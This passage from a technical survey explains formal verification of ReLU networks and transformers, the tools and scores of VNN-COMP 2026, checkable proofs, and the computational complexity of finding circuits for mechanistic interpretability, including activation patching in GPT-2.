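where a is 0 or 1. Setting a to 0 forces h to be 0, and setting it to 1 forces h to equal z. The solver first lets a take any value from 0 to 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program, and then branches on the values of a. The linear program uses both lower lines, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, so in the example it finds the correct maximum of 1 immediately, with no slope to choose. But solving a linear program for every case takes much longer than multiplying matrices, so this approach suits smaller networks.

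Satisfiability-based search also records combinations of guesses that failed, so that it doesn't repeat them. NeuralSAT, for example, guesses whether some units are on or off and uses linear bounds to check whether a counterexample could still exist. If not, it looks for a smaller combination of those guesses that already rules one out. If it finds that no counterexample can have units 3 and 7 both on, it records the clause "unit 3 is off or unit 7 is off", which rules out a quarter of all on/off patterns. Without such clauses, a search might run into the same conflict in thousands of branches.

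In practice the methods overlap. *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* (2026) lists NeuralSAT, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and PyRAT as leading tools, and all four combine a form of branch and bound with linear relaxation. α,β-CROWN adds the constraints from each split directly to its bound calculation, so it rarely needs a separate solver. It also adds cutting planes, which are inequalities that hold for the real network but exclude some of the impossible values the relaxation allows.

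### Two copies of one network

The two-copy test described earlier for 0/1 inputs also works for real-valued ones. The copies share every input except i, which each copy can set to any value in its range. If a verifier proves that the two outputs differ by at most δ, changing i alone never moves the output by more than δ. If δ is 0, the output does not depend on i on the permitted inputs.

A verifier should bound the difference between the two copies' outputs directly, because bounding each output separately makes the bounds on the difference too loose. For example, the network that computes the larger of two inputs always outputs x₁ when x₁ is between 3 and 4 and x₂ is between 1 and 2. The exact range for each copy is therefore 3 to 4. Subtracting these ranges gives a difference between −1 and 1, which doesn't prove that the output is independent of x₂.

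We can now track the difference between the two copies through the network. Let d be the second copy's x₂ minus the first copy's. In this range, h₁ and h₂ are always on and h₃ is always off, so h₁ changes by −d, h₂ changes by d, and h₃ does not change. The output changes by −d + d = 0, so it does not depend on x₂ in this range.

Units that can switch are only slightly harder to handle. If a unit's weighted sum changes by d between the two copies, its output changes by some amount between 0 and d. So if the weighted sum is the same in both copies, the output is too, even when the verifier doesn't know whether the unit is on.

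A tolerance helps when the cancellation is inexact, as in the version of this network from Bollig with less tidy weights. On the same range of inputs, its output changes by about −0.0019d, so a test with a tolerance of 0.01 proves the effect is negligible. Exact cancellation is probably rare in trained networks, so an exact test would leave nearly every edge in the dependency graph.

Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, use two copies of the network for a related problem. They let every input differ by up to ε between the copies and check whether the copies can output different classes. Every useful classifier fails this test at its decision boundary, so they consider only pairs where the first copy's confidence is above a threshold. A weaker version requires high confidence from both copies.

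In one of their examples, both copies receive the same input, so the outputs must be equal. Subtracting separate bounds allows a difference from −1 to 1, while tracking the difference through the layers gives exactly 0. The two copies need some variables in common for this to work, but not all. For an input between 0 and 1 with ε = 0.1, Athavale and colleagues write the two values as

0.5 + 0.45s + 0.05p and 0.5 + 0.45s + 0.05q,

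where s, p and q each range from −1 to 1. Both values stay between 0 and 1, they differ by at most 0.1, and every such pair is possible.

Splitting an input range can also make a verifier miss pairs of inputs. If it restricts both copies first to inputs below 0.5 and then to inputs above it, neither case contains the pair 0.49 and 0.51. Splitting the range of s instead gives one case covering 0 to 0.55 and another covering 0.45 to 1, so no pair is lost. In a dependency test, the verifier can split the shared inputs as usual, but if it splits the range of input i, it must check every combination of halves for the two copies.

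The previous method for this property handled networks of up to 15 ReLU units. Athavale and colleagues verified one with 561 inputs and 500 units in under 3 seconds for ε = 0.001, at every confidence threshold they tried. Verifying an aircraft collision-avoidance network with 300 units took 182 seconds at a threshold of 0.99 and 6,742 seconds at 0.7, and timed out at 0.6. The larger network may have been faster to verify partly because its training penalised large weights. A dependency test is simpler because only one input differs, but that input may have to vary over its whole range instead of by 0.001, which makes the bounds looser.

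The first version of VNN-LIB, the field's common format for specifications, allowed only one network with one input and one output. To ask a question about two copies of a network, users had to merge them into a single larger network, which stopped verifiers from sharing bounds between the copies. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) allows several networks in one property. A user can declare that one network is identical to another, or that it has the same structure but different weights. Specifications can also refer to hidden units, so a user can test whether a particular internal value depends on an input.

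### The 2026 competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) gives the best comparison of current tools. In July 2026, 13 tools competed on cloud machines of equal cost (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The main track had 3,373 tasks in 24 benchmarks. Each task consisted of a network, a property and a time limit, often between 20 seconds and a few minutes.

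Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer, lost 150 for a wrong one, and got zero for not answering. The best tool on each benchmark scored 100 and the others received a proportional share, so the highest possible total was 2,400. The table shows seven of the tools.

| Tool | Score | Tasks solved | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
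| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 1149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 1055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |

Vibecheck was a new verifier that combined most of the methods described above. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and never branches. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but completed only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982. So simple searches find most of the counterexamples that any tool finds, and branching is needed mainly for proofs.

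The count of wrong answers includes invalid or missing counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate, an early prototype, had 955, and its developer blames a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58, ACT had 10 and SobolBox had 2. Of NeuralSAT's wrong answers, 86 came from one sentence-classification benchmark. The penalties reduced NeuralSAT's scores on two benchmarks to zero, and without them it would have finished third instead of fourth.

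The true answer to most tasks is unknown, so a false proof is usually discovered only when another tool finds a counterexample. SobolBox estimates its output ranges from samples, so its claims that a property holds are not proofs, but it rarely lost points for them. The SoundnessBench benchmark tests for false proofs with hidden counterexamples that standard searches have trouble finding. α,β-CROWN found 45 of these and Vibecheck 39, but PyRAT found only 7. α,β-CROWN's one wrong answer was on this benchmark.

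The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The largest network, the image classifier VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Some of those properties let only a few pixels vary, so presumably most units could not switch. Another benchmark encodes random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all 100 tasks. On binarised networks for recognising traffic signs, no tool proved any of the 45 properties, but at least 36 are false, so at most nine could have been proved.

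Verifiers have improved greatly on the standard collision-avoidance benchmark, which consists of 186 tasks on small networks with five inputs and 300 ReLU units each. Verification originally took anywhere from seconds to days, and some tasks never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 tasks with a limit of 116 seconds per task.

A network can easily be made harder to verify without changing its outputs. The ReluSplitter benchmark contains networks rewritten so that units that were always on or always off can switch, along with some of the original networks. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still solved all 120 tasks, but PyRAT solved 94 and SuperSimple 52.

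Networks trained to be provably robust can also be hard to verify. Before the competition, α,β-CROWN ran on 60,000 tasks from six such image classifiers and timed out on 2,994 of them, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per task. The timeout rate ranged from 1.3% to 14.3% across the classifiers. For one type of image and a small permitted change, widening the network raised the rate from 6.6% to 14.3%, but with a larger permitted change the width made almost no difference. The competition used a sample of 60 tasks weighted towards the hard ones. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 and Vibecheck solved 33.

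Two smaller benchmarks used the new format for properties of several networks. The first compared collision-avoidance networks with the same structure but different weights. α,β-CROWN solved all 50 tasks, with 46 proofs and 4 counterexamples, while PyRAT solved 40 and Vibecheck 38. The second tested monotonicity, meaning that raising an input never moves the output in the wrong direction. This is close to a dependency test because it compares two runs of one network. All 50 properties were false, so the benchmark showed that tools can find violations but couldn't test whether they can prove there are none.

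α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The main track then had 16 benchmarks, so the total scores for the two years are not comparable.

### Rounding errors

Most verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, so their guarantees can fail on a real computer. Rounding can create dependencies that do not exist in the mathematical model. In the network that computes the larger of two inputs, if x₁ = 1, exact arithmetic gives an output of 1 for every negative x₂. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, x₂ = −1 gives h₁ = 2 and h₃ = 1, so y = 1. But when x₂ = −100,000,000, h₁ should be 100,000,001, and the computer rounds it to 100,000,000, which equals h₃, so y = 0.

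Such large inputs are unusual, but small errors also matter when an output is close to the limit in the specification. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the specification's constraints, so one tool could prove a property and another could refute it, and both results would count as correct.

The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers then run the network on that input in a fixed software environment. If an output misses its required range by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but its counterexample can't be used to penalise a tool that proved the property. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on how one runs the network.

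A VNN-LIB 2.0 specification normally uses the network's own number types, such as 32-bit floating point. Its author can explicitly declare the values to be real numbers instead, which lets the verifier ignore rounding but means accepting that the result may not hold for the network as it runs. Roy and colleagues allow this because many existing tools can't yet reason about rounding. PyRAT's developers, however, say that its results on ordinary processors account for floating-point errors.

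### Proofs that another program can check

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. When a tool reports that no counterexample exists, users have to trust thousands of lines of optimised code, and the competition shows that such code sometimes goes wrong. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains the alternative, in which the verifier writes out a proof and a much simpler program checks it, so users need to trust only the checker.

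Such a proof can be very short. To show that y = max(0, x + 1) − max(0, x) can't reach 1.5 for x between −1 and 1, suppose it does. With h for the second unit again, this means x + 1 − h ≥ 1.5. The definition of a ReLU unit gives h − x ≥ 0. Adding the two inequalities gives 1 ≥ 1.5, which is false. In general, whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution, multiplying them by suitable nonnegative numbers and adding the results gives a contradiction like this. The verifier finds the multipliers, and the checker only has to do the arithmetic.

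Branch and bound needs one such contradiction for every case it closes, so the proof grows with the number of cases. Because verification is coNP-complete, some true properties have no short proofs of any kind unless NP = coNP. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports that proofs are extremely large in practice. Its best algorithm for removing unnecessary parts reduced their size by 37% to 82% on average, and the time to check them by 30% to 88%.

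Producing proofs also slows down the search. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that large proofs use a lot of memory, and that verifiers must switch off any optimisation that the proof format doesn't support. It proposes proving a property for a simplified network whose guarantees carry over to the original, which should make the proofs shorter.

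Only a few verifiers produce proofs. The best known is Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. Marabou originally checked its own proofs, and researchers later wrote an independent checker in Imandra, a language designed for formal proof. *PICID* (2025) identifies only one checker that has itself been formally verified, and that checker does not support some basic optimisations, which limits it to small networks. PICID combines Marabou's proofs with those of a satisfiability solver in a standard format, and ran significantly faster than two existing tools that use the same format. As a longer-term goal, VNN-COMP's organisers hope to require a proof for every claim that a property holds.

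### Transformers

Language models are harder to bound than ReLU networks of similar size. In a transformer, each attention head compares positions in the text by multiplying pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. It adds up the products, turns the sums into weights with a softmax, and multiplies those weights by other values that also depend on the input.

Products are hard to bound tightly with linear relaxation. If a and b both lie between −1 and 1, the tightest linear inequalities that always hold for the product ab include ab ≥ a + b − 1 and ab ≤ a − b + 1. At a = b = 0 the product is 0, but the inequalities allow anything from −1 to 1. For a ReLU unit whose weighted sum has the same range, the relaxation allows only 0 to 1/2 when the sum is 0. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, adds up 64 such products for every comparison, so the errors can accumulate quickly. Huang, Wei and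 colleagues introduce two new kinds of linear bound for these products in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*. The bounds have adjustable parameters, much like the slopes in α-CROWN.

The transformers in the competition's benchmark are very small, with two or three layers, three attention heads and about 70,000 parameters. They classify small images with about 60% accuracy, and their designers replaced the usual normalisation step with a simpler one. α,β-CROWN proved that 123 of 200 images keep their class when each pixel changes by up to 1/255. These were fairly hard cases, because the designers had already removed the images that a basic CROWN-like method could easily verify.

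ACT reported proofs for all 200, which is surprising for a tool that came tenth overall. The designers had also removed every image for which they could find a counterexample, so they warn that the benchmark may not reveal false proofs. ACT's result could be correct, but there is no counterexample to refute it or checkable proof to confirm it.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a zonotope method to the attention heads of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. In the model's second layer, the zonotope method certified 47.9% of 480 cases when the inputs could vary by 0.001, while CROWN certified 0.2%. CROWN did better than plain intervals on small models but worse on GPT-2. These certificates cover attention patterns near the start of a 12-layer model under very small input changes, and they don't cover which word the model predicts.

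*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also uses zonotopes for language models, and notes that the leading verifiers usually give up completeness to handle large networks. In September 2026, the team behind NeuralSAT released a paper on ZonoGPT, which is meant to extend zonotope bounds to large GPT models.

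## The difficulty of finding the circuit behind a behaviour

Verifiers deal with a network's inputs and outputs. Finding which internal parts produce a behaviour means searching for a circuit, a subset of the network's units or connections thought to produce it. Many researchers hope that a network's abilities come from circuits small enough for people to study one at a time. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, worked out how hard it is to find such circuits in ReLU networks with a yes-or-no output. Any one circuit is easy to test on a single input, but a network with n hidden units has 2^n possible circuits, and the difficulty is in choosing among them.

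### Five meanings of "circuit"

Take a network with two 0/1 inputs, x and y, and three hidden units:

- h₁ = max(0, x)
- h₂ = max(0, y)
- h₃ = max(0, x − y)

It outputs 1 when h₁ + h₂ + h₃ is positive, so it computes "x or y".

| x, y | h₁, h₂, h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 |

Removing a hidden unit means setting its output to 0. The input and output units always stay. Adolfi and colleagues define several kinds of circuit, which give different answers even here:

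- A **sufficient circuit** gives the same output as the whole network when all other hidden units are absent. For the input (1, 0), h₁ alone is sufficient, and so is h₃ alone.
- An **ablation set** changes the output when one removes it. For (1, 0), removing h₁ or h₃ alone changes nothing, because each can replace the other, but removing both changes the output to 0.
- A **clamping set** changes the output when one fixes its units at some given value. For (0, 0), fixing h₂ at 1 changes the output to 1. Ablation can't do this because every hidden unit is already 0.
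- A **patching set** carries an output from one input to others. One runs the network on (0, 0) but replaces h₁ with its value from the run on (1, 0). The output is then 1, as it was for (1, 0), so h₁ is a patching set for this pair.
- A **necessary set** contains at least one unit from every sufficient circuit. For (1, 0), it must include both h₁ and h₃.

Each definition has a local version, which covers one input or a short list of inputs, and a global version, which covers all inputs. The circuit {h₁} agrees with the network on three of the four inputs but not on (0, 1). Two minimal circuits, {h₁, h₂} and {h₂, h₃}, are sufficient for all four inputs.

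### Turning a graph into a network

The problem of finding a sufficient circuit with at most u units for one input is NP-complete. It is in NP because a suitable circuit is itself a short proof, which takes one run to check. To prove hardness, Adolfi and colleagues translate Clique, the problem of finding k vertices in a graph that are all adjacent to one another, into a question about circuits. Their network has four layers:

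1. One input unit, set to 1.
2. One unit for each vertex of the graph, which copies the input.
3. One unit for each edge. It adds the units for the two ends of the edge and subtracts 1, so it outputs 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise.
4. One output unit, which adds up the edge units and subtracts k(k − 1)/2 − 1. The network answers "yes" if the result is positive, which takes at least k(k − 1)/2 active edge units.

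The whole network outputs "yes" if the graph has at least k(k − 1)/2 edges. The problem is to decide whether some circuit with at most k + k(k − 1)/2 + 2 units also outputs "yes".

If the graph has a clique of size k, the clique's k vertex units and k(k − 1)/2 edge units, together with the input and output units, fit the budget exactly. Conversely, any sufficient circuit needs k(k − 1)/2 active edge units, and each of these needs both of its vertex units. Fewer than k vertices can't have that many edges between them, so the circuit must contain at least k vertex units. The budget allows no more than k, so the circuit has exactly k vertices, and they form a clique because there is an edge between every pair.

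For example, let k = 3. A triangle with a fourth vertex attached to one corner has four vertices and four edges, which gives a network of 10 units. The smallest sufficient circuit in that network has 8 units: the triangle's three vertices and three edges, plus the input and output. A square also has four vertices and four edges, but any three of its edges touch all four vertices, so the smallest sufficient circuit in its network has 9 units.

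The construction implies W[1]-hardness as well as NP-hardness. The network always has four layers, one input, one output and weights of only 0 and 1, and its biases and the circuit budget depend only on k. Clique is W[1]-hard with k as the parameter, so finding a sufficient circuit is W[1]-hard even with depth, weight size and circuit size all as parameters. Looking only for small circuits in shallow networks therefore does not make the problem fixed-parameter tractable. The problem is fixed-parameter tractable when the parameter is the total number of units, or depth and width together, but only because one can then try every circuit.

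Counting the circuits within the budget is hard for the same reason. Each one corresponds to exactly one clique of size k, so the number of circuits equals the number of cliques, and computing that number is #P-complete.

### Circuits that work on every input

The network built from a graph has only one input unit. When that input is 0, every circuit outputs "no", as the whole network does, so the reduction also shows that finding a globally sufficient circuit is NP-hard. The general problem is harder, because a single run is no longer enough to check a circuit. Checking it requires showing that it agrees with the network on every input, which is a verification problem. Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding a globally sufficient circuit of bounded size is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

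A reduction from a problem about logical formulas shows where the extra difficulty comes from. Given an OR of ANDs that is true under every assignment, with at most three literals in each AND, it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete to decide whether some k of the ANDs are enough to keep the formula always true. The formula can be turned into a network with one hidden unit for each AND, which outputs 1 when that AND is true and 0 otherwise. The network answers "yes" when any hidden unit is on, so it always answers "yes". A circuit with k hidden units does the same exactly when at least one of the corresponding k ANDs is true under every assignment.

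For any single input, one hidden unit in this network is enough, provided its AND is true on that input. Finding a few units that together cover all the inputs is hard, even with only one hidden layer.

The table gives the results of Adolfi and colleagues for the other kinds of circuit.

| Question about a ReLU network | One input | All inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit of at most u units? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
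| How many such circuits are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Can removing at most u units change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Can clamping at most u units change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Can patching at most u units carry an output over? | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Is there a necessary set of at most u units? | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive the removal of any u units from a given group? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |

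Necessary sets look harder to find than ablation sets because every circuit that avoids a necessary set has to fail, whereas for an ablation set only the circuit left after removing it has to fail. Suppose three hidden units a, b and c all equal 1, and the network answers "yes" when a − b + c is positive. Removing a makes the sum 0 and changes the answer, but a is not necessary because c alone also gives "yes". Adolfi and colleagues place the global version in Σ₂ᵖ as well. This is not obvious from their definition, which seems to need a third quantifier because it requires a set such that, for every circuit that avoids the set, there is an input on which the circuit fails.

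The last row of the table covers redundancy. For one input, the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the size of the group, since a group of 20 units has only about a million subsets to remove. For all inputs, Adolfi and colleagues place the problem between coNP and the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. With 0/1 inputs it should be in coNP, because one input and one set of units are enough to refute the claim that the group is redundant.

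Finding a sufficient circuit for one input is in NP, so one can translate it into a satisfiability problem in polynomial time and use a satisfiability solver. Such solvers often do well in practice. The same approach applies to local ablation, clamping and patching. A Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem has no such translation unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

### Approximately smallest circuits

Even a circuit that is nearly as small as possible can be hard to find. For sufficient circuits, Adolfi and colleagues rule out polynomial-time algorithms that always come within a fixed number of units of the smallest, and approximation schemes, which would come within any chosen percentage of it. Under standard assumptions, three weaker kinds of algorithm are also impossible: those that are wrong on only a small number of instances, those that are right with high probability on every instance, and those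 that are always right and usually fast. All five results also hold for ablation, clamping, patching and necessary sets.

These results do not rule out an algorithm that always finds a circuit at most twice as large as the smallest, because such an algorithm would not be an approximation scheme. They also do not rule out a method that fails on 1% of networks of a given size. There are exponentially many such networks, so 1% of them is far more than the "small number of instances" in the theorem.

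### Units that respond to a concept

Some questions about internal units are easy. One of the oldest is which units respond to a particular concept, such as a face. Neuroscientists sometimes call such units gnostic or "grandmother" neurons. Given two lists of inputs and a threshold t, Adolfi and colleagues look for at least k units that are at or above t on every input in the first list and below t on every input in the second. This only requires running the network once on each input and comparing the recorded values with t. The complexity is open when the inputs are not listed explicitly and the condition has to hold over all possible inputs.

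A unit found this way may not affect the output. In the example network, h₁ is 1 exactly when x is 1, but removing h₁ never changes the output, because h₂ and h₃ are sufficient without it. The search stays easy if we also require that removing the unit changes the output, since checking this takes only one more run for each unit and input.

### Quasi-minimal circuits

In a minimal sufficient circuit, no smaller part is sufficient, so removing any unit breaks the circuit. A quasi-minimal circuit is a sufficient circuit with at least one known unit whose removal breaks it. The other units may or may not matter. Adolfi and colleagues show how to find a quasi-minimal circuit for a single input in polynomial time.

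Removing the hidden units one at a time, in a fixed order, gives a chain of circuits. The first is the whole network, which gives the right output. The last has no hidden units, and the search requires that it give the wrong output. Somewhere along the chain, then, removing one more unit changes the output from right to wrong, and binary search is enough to find such a point.

Suppose that, for some input, eight hidden units add 3, −2, −1, 2, −1, 2, 1 and 1 to the output unit's sum, and the network outputs 1 when the sum is at least 3. At each step, the search tests the circuit halfway between one that works and one that fails.

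| Step | Units removed | Remaining sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the chain | none | 5 | 1 |
| End of the chain | 1 to 8 | 0 | 0 |
| First test | 1 to 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Second test | 1 to 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Third test | 1 to 5 | 4 | 1 |

The circuit {6, 7, 8} gives the right output, and removing unit 6 breaks it. The search took three tests and would take about 20 with a million units.

However, the circuit is larger than it needs to be. Units 6 and 7 add up to 3, so unit 8 is unnecessary, and unit 1 is enough by itself. The search missed unit 1 because it came first in the removal order. If unit 1 comes last, the search finds the circuit {1} in three tests. So a good guess about which units matter, perhaps based on weights or gradients, can lead to a much smaller circuit, although it can't guarantee the smallest one.

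The same method works for patching. If two runs give different outputs, copying every hidden unit from one run into the other carries the output over, while copying none does not. Binary search along the chain finds a unit that changes whether the output carries over. The complexity of finding a quasi-minimal circuit that works for all inputs is open. The chain argument still applies, so a search would need only about log₂ n calls to a verifier, but each call could take exponential time.

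One might hope to reach a minimal circuit by removing units one at a time until no more can go. This works for sufficient reasons, because adding input features to one never spoils it. Circuits lack this property. Suppose units p and q both output 1 and feed two further units:

- r = max(0, 9p + 9q − 9)
- s = max(0, 10 − 4p − 4q)

The network outputs 1 when r + s is at least 10. With all four units (p, q, r and s) present, r = 9 and s = 2, so the sum is 11. Removing either p or q lowers the sum to 6, removing r lowers it to 2, and removing s lowers it to 9. A search that removes one unit at a time would therefore stop with all four units still in place. But removing p, q and r together raises s to 10, so s alone is enough.

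Adolfi and colleagues leave open whether a minimal circuit of any size can be found in polynomial time, even for one input. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes four degrees of minimality, of which quasi-minimality is the weakest. Automated circuit discovery often removes components one by one if removing them has little effect. Adolfi and colleagues argue that a polynomial-time procedure like this is unlikely to find minimal circuits but well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones, which could explain why the circuits it returns are useful in some ways but contain unnecessary parts.

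### Why input features behave differently

Finding the smallest sufficient set of input features is harder for one decision (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) than for all settings (coNP-complete). Finding the smallest sufficient circuit is instead easier for one input (NP-complete) than for all inputs (Σ₂ᵖ-complete). These results are compatible because checking sufficiency is a different task for features than for circuits, and because only the feature problem over all settings has a unique minimal solution.

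A circuit is sufficient for one input if it gives the right output when the other units are set to 0, which takes one run to check. Checking whether a set of features is sufficient for one input means considering every way of filling in the other features, and there can be exponentially many. Extending the check to all inputs makes it much harder for circuits but not for features, because the feature check for one input already covers many others.

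The other factor is choice, because a network can have more than one minimal globally sufficient circuit. The example network has two, {h₁, h₂} and {h₂, h₃}, and the unit they share, h₂, is not sufficient alone. In contrast, as explained earlier, there is only one minimal global sufficient reason, which consists of the features that matter for at least one input.

| What one is looking for | Checking one set | Always a single minimal set? | Finding a set within a size limit |
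|---|---|---|---|
| Features of a decision tree, one decision | P | no | NP-complete |
| Features of a decision tree, all settings | P | yes | P |
| Features of a ReLU network, one decision | coNP-complete | no | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Features of a ReLU network, all settings | coNP-complete | yes | coNP-complete |
| Circuit in a ReLU network, one input | P | no | NP-complete |
| Circuit in a ReLU network, all inputs | coNP-complete | no | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

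In each row, finding a set is as hard as checking one if the minimal set is unique, and one level harder if it is not. In the decision tree results that Bassan and colleagues collect and extend, checking is easy in both cases, so only the need to choose among minimal sets can explain the difference. Having many minimal sets doesn't always make the choice hard, though. For a single threshold unit, the ranking method described earlier finds a smallest local set in polynomial time.

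A more direct test removes only uniqueness from the feature problem. In *Less Is Harder Than More*, Simas (2026) studied which inputs can be deleted from a fixed system without changing its decisions. If every combination of input values is possible, there is only one minimal set of inputs to keep. Checking even a single deletion is then coNP-complete when a compact logic circuit computes the scores behind the decisions. If some combinations are impossible, there can be several minimal sets, as in the earlier example of two inputs that always have the same value. Simas proved that finding one within a size limit is then Σ₂ᵖ-complete, when the permitted combinations also have a compact description. So without uniqueness, the global feature problem is as hard as the global circuit problem.

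Only some combinations of hidden-unit values ever occur, as with inputs that have missing combinations. In the example network, h₁, h₂ and h₃ take four of the eight possible combinations. Across those four, h₁ and h₂ are enough to determine the output, and so are h₂ and h₃. If all eight could occur, the output would depend on all three units, so together they would form the only minimal set.

Simas also measured how much the range of inputs matters for a digit classifier based on a decision tree. The classifier reads 16 image blocks, each with four possible values. On 510 distinct held-out images, 11 blocks were enough to preserve every prediction. Over all 4^16 possible images, about 4.3 billion, the minimum was 15. For each of the four extra blocks, Simas gives a pair of images that shows why it is needed. Simas used the tree's structure to check all the images without listing them.

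Circuits that pass tests on a dataset can fail outside it in a similar way. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that the gap between local and global complexity partly explains these failures, which the literature calls interpretability illusions. A simpler explanation may be enough in many cases. A search run only on certain inputs can discard units that matter on others, however much computing power is available. In the example network, a search that left out (0, 1) could return {h₁}, which would pass every test on the inputs it used.

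### Trained networks and transformers

Like the earlier hardness results, these concern the worst case, and trained networks may have structure that makes circuits easier to find. For example, many circuits may produce the same behaviour. A heuristic would then be more likely to find one, but it would be less clear which one explains what the network does. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests that circuits in trained networks are not easy to find, because existing heuristics often disagree with one another and return circuits that don't reproduce the network's behaviour. This is weak evidence that the problem is hard, since a poor heuristic can also fail on an easy problem.

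The tractability results carry over to transformers, since selecting responsive units and searching for a quasi-minimal circuit only require running the model with some units removed or replaced. The local problems also stay in NP, because checking a proposed circuit still takes one run per input.

Hardness should also carry over to transformers when the candidates are individual neurons. Transformers contain blocks of ordinary feedforward layers, and Adolfi and colleagues conclude that their results bear on neuron-level circuits there. If a transformer's attention layers contribute nothing, it is essentially a stack of these blocks, and the encoding of an OR of ANDs needs only one hidden layer. But many transformers use smoother activations than ReLU and rescale values between layers, so the proofs would need some adjustment.

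The theorems don't settle the case where the candidates are larger components, such as whole attention heads. The small version of GPT-2 has 144 heads, a fixed and fairly small number, but they still form about 2 × 10^43 subsets. The theorems also require a circuit to reproduce a yes-or-no output exactly. In practice, researchers often accept a circuit whose numerical output is close to the network's on average, and Adolfi and colleagues leave the complexity of that version to future work.

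## Estimating internal dependencies by intervention and regression

Exact circuit searches are infeasible for language models, so researchers estimate internal dependencies by changing a model's internal values or by recording them on many inputs. In a transformer, they usually treat each attention head and each feedforward block (MLP) as a node. Every node reads from a running total called the residual stream and adds its output to it, so it can influence every node in later layers. Each of these possible influences is an edge. *Beyond Patching* (2026) reports on the order of 10,000 edges in GPT-2 Small, and the larger Pythia-410m has 80,581. Researchers score the edges for one behaviour at a time and keep the highest-scoring ones as a circuit.

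### Activation patching

Activation patching needs pairs of prompts that call for different answers. A common test is indirect object identification (IOI). After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model should predict "Mary". A corrupted version changes the names so that this answer is no longer right. Testing one node takes three steps:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and record every node's output.
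2. Do the same for the corrupted prompt.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but replace one node's output with its value from the corrupted run and let all later nodes recompute.

The node's score is the resulting change in some measure of the answer, typically the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. To test a single edge, one changes only what one later node receives. The first two runs can be reused for every edge, but each edge needs its own third run, so testing 10,000 edges on 100 pairs of prompts takes about a million runs. Patching also works in the other direction, by running the corrupted prompt and restoring one clean value.

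Patching exactly measures the effect of changing one edge, but that effect can be a poor guide to what the output depends on. Suppose a few internal paths all carry the value 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

| Output | Effect of corrupting one path | Effect of restoring one path |
|---|---|---|
| max(a, b) | none | rises from 0 to 1 |
| min(a, b) | falls from 1 to 0 | none |
| median of a, b and c | none | none |

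With max(a, b), either path can replace the other, like two of the hidden units in the previous section's example. A test that removes one edge at a time therefore rates both as irrelevant, although removing both changes the output from 1 to 0. Restoring one path at a time detects both, but this method misses both paths in min(a, b). With the median of three values, neither removing nor restoring a single path changes the output, so one has to patch two paths together, and 10,000 edges form about 50 million pairs.

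Real models have this kind of redundancy. In GPT-2, attention heads called name movers copy the right name to the output in the IOI task, and backup heads take over when the name movers are removed. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, found that standard patching scores the backups higher (0.74) than the name movers (0.14). When they averaged over many sets of patched heads and held some later heads at their clean values to prevent them from compensating, the name movers scored higher (1.16 against 0.60). For max(a, b), patching both inputs together would help, but holding other paths fixed would not, because b is already 1 before a is removed.

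Their search method, JuntaLearner, patches sampled sets of heads and uses gradients to favour sets with larger effects. The computation it needs does not grow with the number of heads. On Llama-3.1-8B it took 14 to 16 minutes for the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for patching every head separately. On the two smaller models they tested, it was slower than separate patching.

### Pruning one edge at a time

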